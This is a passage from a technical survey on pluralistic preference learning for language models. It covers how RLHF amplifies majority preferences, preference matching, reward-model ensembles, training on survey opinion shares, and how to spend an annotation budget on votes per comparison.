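An exact method exists, but it needs a vote from every type of user on every comparison, and it uses only the unanimous ones. If there are equally many users of each type and they vote by the Bradley–Terry formula, then

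$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = e^{\,\text{sum of the gaps}},$$

so unanimous votes tend to go to the response with the higher average value. We can treat the users in the grant example as five equal types, four with high incomes and one with a low income. When all five agree, the odds are 403 to 1 in favour of including the information, which is the better choice on average. But they agree on only about one comparison in 190, so each usable label costs about 950 votes.

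Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable if there are more than three types and the policy trains directly on the votes. Any loss that depends on a comparison only through the policy's own probabilities, and reliably leads to the best policy, has to discard every comparison with a disagreement. In a test on HH-RLHF with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers drew new votes for each comparison until all three types agreed, so the test did not measure the effect of losing the discarded votes.

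A developer can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type of annotator and averaging the models' scores. This uses all the votes, but the developer must know each annotator's type, collect enough votes from each type, and train and store more models.

Averaging also has a technical advantage over the rule in MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores changes neither the predicted votes nor the order of the averages, but it can change which group counts as worst off.

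### Simulated users and real ones

Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from simulated people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates personalised reward models on three tests it describes as widely used, all of which rely on simulated users. Two are versions of the data that Choi and colleagues used. The third is PersonalLLM, whose users are weighted combinations of existing reward models. Methods like LoRe assume almost exactly this about people, so success on PersonalLLM is weak evidence that the assumption holds for humans.

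Some researchers do use real annotators. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests its method on 1,287 people from PRISM, with about six conversations each, and on 40 annotators of Reddit summaries, with about 3,750 comparisons each. Many products will have users more like those in PRISM, who each provide little information. The 40 summary annotators provide much more, but they are too few to reveal how tastes vary in a large population. Current reward models also have plenty of room to improve at predicting individual users' preferences. The best one scores 75.9% on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability.

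### Demographics and privacy

Halpern and colleagues argue that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. This would make demographic groups a less reliable substitute for vote histories, though a convenient one, since a new user could state their age or country. They cite Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), whose *PERSONA* dataset contains the preferences of 1,586 invented people, all played by GPT-4. No single trait dominated these characters' judgments. Human participants often agreed with language models about what a character would prefer, but they were imitating the character too, so their answers don't show how real people with those traits would choose.

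Data from real annotators also suggest that knowing a person's demographic group does little to predict their ratings. The gender gap in toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues found is equivalent to about 50% of women and 45% of men giving a "toxic" rating. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing "not toxic" for everyone is right 52.5% of the time, and knowing each person's gender does not improve on that. Demographic data are still useful for checking whether a model serves one group worse than another, but a person's own votes are likely to be a better guide to what that person wants.

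Those votes can also be sensitive. Replacing names with numbers protects people only partly, because someone who repeatedly picks religious replies to questions about grief has probably revealed their faith. Detailed profiles like those in PRISM add to the risk, because a rare combination of traits could identify someone. Storing a vector instead of the votes does not solve this if one of the vector's numbers correlates with religion.

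The risk depends on what the developer needs to keep. Ensembles trained on vote shares need no identities. Group models need identities during training, but the developer can then delete the link between votes and people. For a model that adapts to each user, the developer has to keep a vector or vote history for as long as that person uses it, or collect new votes each time.

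## From a preference distribution to a model's answers

Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated. If 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, it scores A higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With typical settings, a policy trained on these scores will give A about 98% of the time, rather than 60%, because policy training amplifies differences in score.

### How policy training amplifies a majority

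For a single prompt, the usual policy-training objective, with its penalty of weight $\tau$ for leaving the starting model, is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \tau \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where the probabilities $\pi(y)$ must add up to 1. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$$r(y) - \tau\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

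Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best policy,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as the starting policy tilted exponentially by the reward. If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, and the reward model reproduces that share, then

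$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either response. At $\tau = 1$, the split stays at 60–40, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Setting $\tau = 0.1$ raises those odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the split becomes 98–2. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose values of $\tau$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

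| People who prefer A | Policy gives A, $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | Practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Practically 100% |

Much of the benefit of soft labels therefore disappears at this step. A reward model trained on majority labels might predict that 80% of users prefer A when only 60% do. At $\tau = 0.1$, correcting that error lowers the language model's probability of answering A from 99.9999% to 98%, so the 40% of users who don't prefer A would still almost always get it.

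Training often stops before it reaches the policy that maximises its objective, and this preserves some variety. But Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this policy is still the wrong target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty, define a target distribution with a single peak. Reversing the direction of the penalty does not by itself solve this, although many researchers expected it to preserve variety.

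With a penalty weight of 1, the trained policy matches the vote share only if the starting model gives A and B equally often. If the starting model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, the trained policy gives A only 14% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so longer responses tend to be much less likely.

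That comparison is between two exact texts, but a model can express the same view in many wordings. If all the religious replies to a grieving user have one score and all the secular replies another, the formula also holds for the two kinds of reply, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the starting model's total probability for each kind. The imbalance between kinds may be much smaller than that between two particular texts, but the exponent $1/\tau$ is the same.

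### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose *preference matching*, which replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety:

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\big].$$

The same steps as before give $\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$. With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so if A's reward is 0.405 higher than the other response's, the best policy produces A 60% of the time, whatever the starting model did. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other bonus based on the response's probability has this effect, apart from added terms that don't change the best policy.

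However, the penalty also keeps the policy writing normal language. OPT-1.3B, a small model, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, nearly all gibberish. Even if each gibberish text has a low score, together they can outweigh all the sensible responses. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, it wrote unreadable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model chooses between at each step, was about 2,344, compared with 7 after standard training.

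Their practical version gives the bonus only to text that is reasonably likely under the starting model, and keeps the ordinary penalty for the rest. They measured the mismatch between the policy and the reward model as a divergence, which is zero when both assign the same odds to a pair of responses. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, which is a serious side effect because people often disagree about length.

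By this measure, the corrected Llama model was still further from the reward model's preferences than a policy that had collapsed completely onto the majority and always gave the higher-scoring response. Such a policy would have a divergence below 0.7. The corrected model's divergence is probably so large partly because the measure compares exact texts, whose probabilities vary greatly with length. The experiment shows an improvement over standard training, but it doesn't show that the policy reproduced a 60–40 split in preferences.

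Slocum and colleagues separate the two jobs of the penalty, with a weight $\alpha$ for variety and a weight $\beta$ for staying close to the starting model. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Standard training sets $\alpha = \beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy follows the vote share, still adjusted by the starting model. But if $\beta$ stays at 0.1, a nonsensical text that is a billion times less likely than a good answer under the starting model becomes only about eight times less likely, before accounting for any difference in reward. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as $\alpha$ approached 1, and that intermediate values worked best. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, their method gave more variety at the same quality than raising the temperature did.

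Neither correction can fix a reward model with the wrong structure. In the earlier example of the grieving user, two replies are secular and nearly identical, one is religious, and people split evenly on every pair. Bradley–Terry training gives all three the same score, so preference matching produces a secular reply two times out of three, though half of the people would choose the religious one.

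### Three targets for one question

Matching the population's shares is only one target a developer might choose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three targets, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the latter paper's invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

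| Target | What a successful model does with the question |
|---|---|
| Covering the range of views (Overton pluralism) | Presents all three positions |
| Following a stated perspective (steerable pluralism) | If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, answers consistently with that priority |
| Reproducing population frequencies (distributional pluralism) | Supports the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers |

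The first target is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some, but not conclusive, evidence for it, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it.

A model can meet one target and miss the others. One that always lists the three positions covers the range of views, but it doesn't argue for any of them or show how many people hold each. A model whose answers exactly match the share of people who hold each position gives each user only one position, and it may fail to follow a request to prioritise access.

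### Ways to use several reward functions

Using an ensemble of reward functions also avoids the exponent. Halpern and colleagues train a separate policy on each function, so each policy can converge on a single response while the set still covers the others. Suppose a function with weight 0.6 scores A highest and one with weight 0.4 scores B highest. Choosing a policy at random by weight then gives A 60% of the time, even if each policy always gives the same answer. They suggest combining the policies' answers, choosing one policy for each user, or sampling by weight. A developer with a reward function for each group can also train one policy to protect the worst-off group.

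The table compares four rules when 60% of users want A and 40% want B. It assumes that the personalised system picks the right policy three times in four for both groups, and that the worst-off rule maximises the lower of the two groups' satisfaction rates.

| Rule | A's supporters get A | B's supporters get B | All users get their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard policy, $\tau = 0.1$ | 98% | 2% | 60% |
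| Sampling by weight | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Protecting the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choosing a policy for each user | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The table omits **one inclusive answer** because such an answer contains both views. It suits advice and public debates, where a user may want to see the alternatives before deciding, and it requires no information about the user. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a single small model to write such answers, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another model to summarise their outputs.

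An inclusive answer will be longer, though, and it can create false balance by giving a fringe position as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has, but add that language models struggle to do this. Many disagreements, such as whether a response should be short or long, don't allow an inclusive answer at all.

**Choosing a policy for each user** gives the highest satisfaction in the table, and users can state their preferences so the system doesn't have to infer them. It suits tone, length and the other matters of taste that caused most of the disagreement in MultiPref. The gain depends on choosing the right policy. At 50% accuracy this rule does no better than the worst-off rule, and stereotypes about a user's group could make it do worse. Halpern and colleagues also warn of echo chambers, where people hear only their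 own views, and argue that a small set of policies limits this risk better than a separate model for each person. The developer still has to decide which perspectives a user may request.

**Sampling policies by weight** gives people who prefer B their choice 40% of the time instead of almost never. It makes sense for creative writing, where users should not all get the same story, and for simulating a survey. But it satisfies fewer people than always giving A, and a user who asks for advice twice may get opposite answers.

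The weights may not match real people either. In the earlier example of short, medium and long responses, sampling would produce long answers 30% of the time, even if nobody likes them best. Halpern and colleagues also calibrate only the reward functions, not the policies' probabilities, mainly because this is easier.

**Protecting the worst-off group** helps most when a compromise exists, such as the short, positive film reviews that would have suited both groups in the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues. Without a compromise, the rule gives each of two groups its choice half the time, so a group with 1% of users would determine half of the answers. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups and compares their welfare. Similarly, Wu and Bodhwani note that when every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one into two can increase its influence even though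 nobody has changed their mind.

The best rule depends on the prompt. An assistant could present several positions on car-free streets, match the length each user prefers, and vary its stories at random. Choosing between these rules is partly a value judgment, so the developer cannot settle it with preference data alone.

### When frequencies are the wrong target

If 20% of annotators prefer an answer with a wrong drug dose because they miss the mistake, a model should not give that dose to one patient in five. Xiao and colleagues therefore want preference matching only for prompts whose answers depend on opinion or taste. They also note that a reward model's scores may be unreliable on some prompts, and matching unreliable scores would be a mistake even on a matter of opinion.

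Safety is a second exception. Suppose 5% of people prefer the answer that explains how to make a weapon. A model that matched that share would give such an answer about 50,000 times per million requests, and anyone who got a refusal could ask again. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that frequency matching repeats common views even when they are harmful, and that random variation is undesirable wherever a developer needs tight control over behaviour. They suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. The developer could then match frequencies among those answers. For example, if three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and the last is unacceptable, the other two would get 62.5% and 37.5%.

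Careless votes cause problems even on harmless prompts. If everyone prefers A but 10% of votes are random, A gets 95% of the votes, and a policy that matches the votes gives the worse answer 5% of the time. Standard training at $\tau = 0.1$ would almost never give that answer. Slocum and colleagues defend some amplification for this reason. When disagreement is random error, favouring the majority removes noise, much as majority voting does. But training amplifies a lasting 60–40 difference in taste by the same formula, so how much amplification a prompt should have depends on what causes the disagreement.

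### Training on survey shares directly

When the possible answers are known in advance, a developer can skip the reward model. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, to reproduce the answers in OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. One question asks what priority the US government should give to spending more on education. Of the respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done.

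If $P(v)$ is the share of people who chose option $v$ and $Q(v)$ the model's probability of answering with that option's letter, the loss is

$$-\sum_v P(v) \ln Q(v).$$

This is the soft-label loss extended to more than two options. It is lowest when $Q$ equals $P$. The policy itself learns the shares, so no later step raises them to a power.

Jo measured the error by Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much probability would have to move between options, and how far, to make the two distributions match. Confusing "top priority" with "should not be done" is therefore a larger error than confusing it with the next option.

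| Method | Mean distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained on survey shares, training questions | 0.12 |
| Trained on survey shares, unseen questions | 0.13 |

The model's error was almost the same on unseen questions as on those used in training. The comparison between 0.22 and 0.13 is slightly inexact because 0.22 is an average over the whole dataset. Choosing a temperature for each question did a little better, but it requires already knowing the survey result. Training on one topic also brought the model's answers closer to the public's on nearly every other topic. Training on questions about politics or COVID-19 especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

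Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people things like what they read besides books (49 said magazines and 43 newspapers). Jo measured the error as total variation distance, the share of probability on the wrong answers, where 1 means no overlap. Training lowered this distance by only 7 points, to 0.67, on unseen questions. None of the original model's answers matched the survey on about 30% of questions, and training reduced that to 20%.

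Training changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks in ways that were hard to predict. After training on opinions, the model did worse on most of the topics that Jo reports from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although its ordinary conversation seemed unaffected. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on MMLU but cut off about a third of its stories early. It also told jokes without punchlines, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?"

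The unfinished jokes may have little to do with matching a distribution. The *Family Feud* answers are a few words long, so the model probably learned to stop early. A comparison model trained only on the most popular answers would have helped to separate the two effects, but Jo did not include one.

Survey answers also differ from preferences over chatbot responses. Someone who calls education spending a top priority might still want a chatbot to explain both sides. Jo's result is good evidence that a model can learn how opinions are distributed, but a developer would still have to decide when the model should answer as a sample of the public would.

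### Testing whether a model represents people

How to evaluate a model's answers depends on what they are meant to achieve. For an inclusive answer, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring coverage, the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people hold. If people hold three views on car-free streets and a model lists four, of which two match, its coverage is 67% and its validity 50%. If only coverage were measured, a model could score well by listing as many views as possible, whether or not anyone holds them.

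Telling a model to answer from a group's perspective works only if it brings the model's answers closer to the group's real answers. A change alone is weak evidence of this, because stereotyping the group would change the answers too. A good test also includes questions on which groups agree, where the instruction should change almost nothing.

A model that predicts how common each view is in a population can have a small total error and still miss a view entirely. For example, if people choose three options in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model gives no probability to a view that one person in ten holds.

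A model can match a population's overall preferences perfectly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one in which 80% of people prefer A and one in which 20% do. A model reverses these rates, choosing A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Over the whole population, both the people and the model choose A 50% of the time, so the overall error is zero even though the model is off by 60 percentage points in each group.

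If a chatbot has no information about its users, frequency matching can only match the overall shares. The reversal harms users when the system adapts to their group. They then get their preferred answer only 32% of the time, compared with 50% if the system ignored groups and 68% if it matched each group's real shares.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested for such errors with four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, age, education and other traits, and prompted models to answer as a member of each. They scored three things, each with a maximum of 1:

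- accuracy, or how close the model's answers are to each group's real ones
- adaptability, or whether the groups differ from one another by the right amount
- structure, or whether the same pairs of groups are similar or different as in the survey.

Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, including some with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the median accuracy was about 0.83 and the median structure only 0.06. The models' answers were fairly close to each group's on average, but the differences between groups in those answers had almost no relation to the real differences. Some of the low structure score may come from the survey itself, because differences between small groups are partly due to chance, and even a perfect model would not reproduce that part.

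Further training did not fix the problem. When da Silva and colleagues trained models on average Mexican survey answers, the models moved 0.038 closer to the Mexican average on a scale from 0 to 1, but their combined score for the three measures within Mexico fell by 0.010. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar gap for a model trained to simulate survey respondents. One measure of its agreement with people was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, though the paper calls the difference only suggestive because the subgroups were small.

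*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recommends separate scores for individuals, subgroups and the whole population. Dividing the population into finer groups reveals more errors but leaves fewer people in each group. If a group's 20 respondents split evenly between two answers, the true share for each answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%, so a model that predicts 65% may not be wrong.

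## What annotations cost and how to spend a fixed budget

More respondents would narrow that range, but each extra judgment costs about as much as the first, because every new annotator has to read both responses. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more judgments per comparison and more comparisons.

### Prices and rates

Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, estimate that labelling each pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week, and the work lasted about nine months. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so the same work would probably cost more at market wages.

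In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) quote a price of $0.67 per judgment for Google Cloud's human annotation service. They paid about $0.0011 per judgment when they used GPT-4o instead, roughly 600 times less.

At these prices, 10,000 human judgments cost between $1,000 and $7,000, and a team like Skywork's would need three to five weeks to make them.

The budget for preference labels may also have to pay for written demonstrations. In experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, demonstrations alone worked best when the budget covered fewer than 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, spending more on preference labels worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

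### One budget spent three ways

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 judgments, each from a randomly chosen person.

| | 10,000 comparisons, 1 vote each | 2,500 comparisons, 4 votes each | 1,000 comparisons, 10 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the vote share when people are evenly divided | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Chance of seeing a split vote when 20% of people dissent | 0% | 59% | 89% |
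| Chance that the majority label is wrong when 60% of people prefer A | 40% | 35% | 27% |

The first row follows from the formula for the standard error of a vote share, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of the population that prefers A and $n$ is the number of votes. Even ten votes give only a rough estimate. If people are evenly divided, the vote share may fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. To reduce the standard error to 0.05, the developer would need 100 votes on each comparison, and the budget would cover only 100 comparisons.

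Collecting four votes is also a poor way to improve majority labels. If the developer breaks ties at random, four votes give the wrong winner as often as three.

### Measuring a model's error

Overlap is most clearly necessary for finding out how far a reward model's predictions are from the truth. If the model predicts a share $q$ and the annotators' vote share is $\bar{v}$, the expected squared error is

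$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{v}-q)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Because of the last term, even a perfect model appears to make errors. When people are evenly split on a comparison, its measured error is 0.25 with one vote and 0.025 with ten.

With at least two votes per comparison, a developer can estimate this term and subtract it. The estimate is the average over all comparisons of

$$\frac{\bar{v}(1-\bar{v})}{n-1}.$$

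With two votes, this is a quarter of the rate at which the two annotators disagree. If they disagree on 40% of comparisons and the measured error is 0.13, subtracting 0.10 leaves a true error of about 0.03, which means a typical gap of 17 percentage points. With one vote, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the developer can't tell whether the error comes from a bad model or from disagreement among people.

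It is easier to decide which of two models is better. Single votes are enough for this, because the extra term is the same for both models and cancels when the developer subtracts one error from the other.

### Why an average needs only one vote per comparison

Now suppose the developer wants one overall figure, such as how often people prefer a new model's responses to an old one's. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true vote share from one comparison to another, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average of $p(1-p)$, which is the variance of a single vote within a comparison. With $N$ comparisons and $n$ votes on each, the variance of the overall average is

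$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nn} = \frac{n\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B},$$

where $B = Nn$ is the budget. The number of votes per comparison appears only in the numerator, so one vote is best. A second vote on the same comparison reduces the noise from annotators, but a vote on a new comparison reduces that noise by the same amount and also makes the sample of comparisons more representative.

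If true vote shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, $\sigma_b^2$ is 1/12 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 1/6. With 10,000 judgments, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with one vote per comparison, 0.7 with four and 1.0 with ten. Matching the precision of 10,000 single votes would take 40,000 judgments with ten votes per comparison.

This assumes that new comparisons are free, which is nearly true when a model writes the responses and prompts are plentiful. If each new comparison costs $c_0$ and each judgment $c_1$, the best number of votes is

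$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1} \cdot \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}},$$

or one vote if the formula gives less than one. With the same spread of vote shares, a comparison that costs twice as much as a judgment deserves two votes, and one that costs eight times as much deserves four. Overlap is therefore a better buy when experts write the prompts.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

Experiments on human evaluation have led to opposite advice. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend one rating per item. They had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators rating each translation. They then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies, and measured how often every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction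 in a repeat. Rating $n$ documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

*Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) supports the same conclusion. People chose between the outputs of two models, and assigning each comparison to one randomly chosen worker required the fewest labels to establish which model was better.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, recommend far more raters, in some cases as many as 100 per item. They simulated human ratings using statistics from real datasets, including one of toxic comments. They also simulated two models, one that drew its ratings from the same distribution as people and one that gave slightly distorted ratings, and checked whether a significance test could tell them apart. For a fixed total number of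 ratings, the test was usually more sensitive with more raters per item, even though this meant rating fewer items.

The studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. Riley and colleagues rank systems by their average score over all documents, and the formula above favours one rating per document for estimating an average. Homan and colleagues mainly measure how close a model comes to the average human rating of each item, so they need a good estimate of that rating for every item. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, more items worked better than more raters.

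With too few votes, a measure of this kind can rank an overconfident prediction above a correct one. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and a developer scores predictions by their absolute distance from the share of votes for A. With one vote, a correct prediction of 60% has an average error of 0.48, while an overconfident prediction of 100% has an average error of only 0.40. With ten votes, the errors are 0.12 and 0.40, so the correct prediction has the lower error. Squared error avoids this problem because the correct prediction has the lowest squared error on average, even with a single vote.

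For reward models, squared error also strengthens the case for single votes. Suppose one model predicts $p$ exactly and another predicts $p + \delta$. The difference between their squared errors on a comparison averages $\delta^2$, with a variance of $4\delta^2 p(1-p)/n$. The mean difference over $B/n$ comparisons has a variance of $4\delta^2 p(1-p)/B$, which does not depend on $n$. If $\delta$ differs between comparisons, as it surely would, more comparisons are better.

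In the study by Homan and colleagues, the simulated models also produced several random ratings per item, as many as there were human raters. Some of the benefit of more ratings therefore came from averaging out the models' randomness. A standard reward model always gives a response the same score, so it wouldn't benefit this way.

Test sets involve a similar choice about the number of responses per prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used a fixed number of simulated comparisons to test how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. With more responses per prompt, accuracy predicted usefulness better when the reward model picked the best of several answers, though the gains soon diminished. More responses made no significant difference when the reward model was used to train a policy.

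### Counting people as well as votes

All these calculations treat votes as independent, but the same person usually judges many comparisons. If one annotator likes long answers, that taste affects all of their votes. When personal leanings have a variance of $\sigma_r^2$ and $R$ people share the work equally, the variance of the average increases by about $\sigma_r^2/R$. Suppose the share of votes for the new model has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across annotators because of their personal leanings. With 20 annotators, this alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points, far more than the 0.5 points from 10,000 single votes. With 200 annotators, it falls to 0.7 points.

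*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tracking raters across items, using samples drawn from real ratings rather than from fitted curves. In DICES, a dataset of opinions on chatbot safety, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. In a dataset of toxic comments, a group of people rated the same batch of 20 comments. One simulated model again matched the human ratings, and the other had 30% of its ratings changed at random. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings needed to detect the difference between the two models, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that total.

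| Dataset | Measure | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Agreement with the most common rating | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| DICES | Distance from the distribution of ratings | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxic comments | Agreement with the most common rating | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |
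| Toxic comments | Distance from the distribution of ratings | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

Ignoring who gave each rating made the tests look more reliable than they were. For agreement on DICES, the p-value at 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when the simulation tracked which rater gave each rating. When only 20% of the second model's ratings were changed, that test did not detect the difference even with 50,000 ratings.

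The best number of raters per item ranged from 1 to 100, so no single number suits every purpose. The high numbers for DICES may reflect the benefit of more ratings per item or of more people in the study. The simulation can't separate the two because every selected rater judged every selected conversation, so 100 ratings per item also meant 100 people, and one rating per item would have meant that a single person judged everything. A developer who gives 200 people 50 different comparisons each gets a varied group even though no comparison is rated twice.

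The smallest sample sizes may also be too optimistic. With 1,000 ratings and 100 per item, the test has only ten conversations. That is enough to detect a model whose ratings are slightly wrong everywhere, as in the simulation, but a real model might fail only on medical questions or only in Hindi, and ten conversations could easily miss that.

### From evaluation to training

The studies above concern evaluation, and training could be different, but there are good reasons to expect single votes to do well there too. Training on a soft label is equivalent to training on each vote separately, so ten votes on one comparison carry as much weight as one vote on each of ten comparisons. The ten comparisons also give the model ten times as many texts to learn from. As long as the model can generalize across similar comparisons, it can learn that a certain kind of response gets 60% of the votes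 even if each pair has only one vote.

Research on classifiers partly supports this. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labelling many examples once each is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly, if examples are cheap and annotators are good enough. Those tasks had a right answer, so repeated labels could only help by correcting mistakes.

A rough exchange rate comes from the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, where merging three votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If three annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate on every comparison, the majority would have reached 81%, so some of their mistakes must have coincided or fallen on the same difficult pairs. For a label that is right with probability $a$, the squared ratio of signal to noise is

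$$\frac{(2a-1)^2}{4a(1-a)},$$

which is 0.24 at 72% and 0.41 at 77%. One merged label is therefore worth about 1.7 single labels but costs as much as three. This treats the researchers' choice as the right answer, which is reasonable for spotting a bad summary but not for matters of taste.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) comes closer to the question because it trained reward models on simulated labels of varying quality and quantity. Its main experiments varied one at a time, first using 40,000 labels at six noise levels, then between 5,000 and 40,000 labels at a fixed noise level. The Bradley–Terry model did better than a simple classifier of good and bad responses when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At the fixed noise level, the classifier did better with every number of labels and improved more steadily as labels were added. The value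 of cleaner labels therefore depends partly on the training method. But because the experiments varied noise and quantity separately, they don't show how many extra labels would make up for a given amount of noise. They also don't cover real disagreement between annotators, because each simulated label was a noisy report of one true score.

Researchers could test this directly with the existing MultiPref annotations. They could train one reward model on a single random vote from every training comparison and another on all four votes from a quarter of them, then measure how well each predicts vote shares on held-out comparisons. Repeating this with a distributional reward model would show whether collecting several votes per comparison helps more when the goal is to predict disagreement.

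### Overlap on part of the data

A developer can collect more votes on some comparisons than on others. With a budget of 10,000 judgments, they could collect one vote on each of 9,000 comparisons and two more votes on 500 of those. This covers only a tenth fewer comparisons than collecting one vote on each. If two random people disagree 40% of the time, the 500 comparisons with three votes will measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to correct a reward model's measured error. Community Alignment has a similar structure.

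The developer should choose the 500 at random, before seeing any votes. Adding votes only where the first two annotators disagree, as in PrivacyAlign, is a cheap way to find contested comparisons, but it makes disagreement look rarer than it is.

Three votes are still too few to show whether the model is right about a particular comparison, so it makes sense to concentrate votes in the test set, for example by giving 100 comparisons 20 votes each.

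### Choosing which comparisons to label

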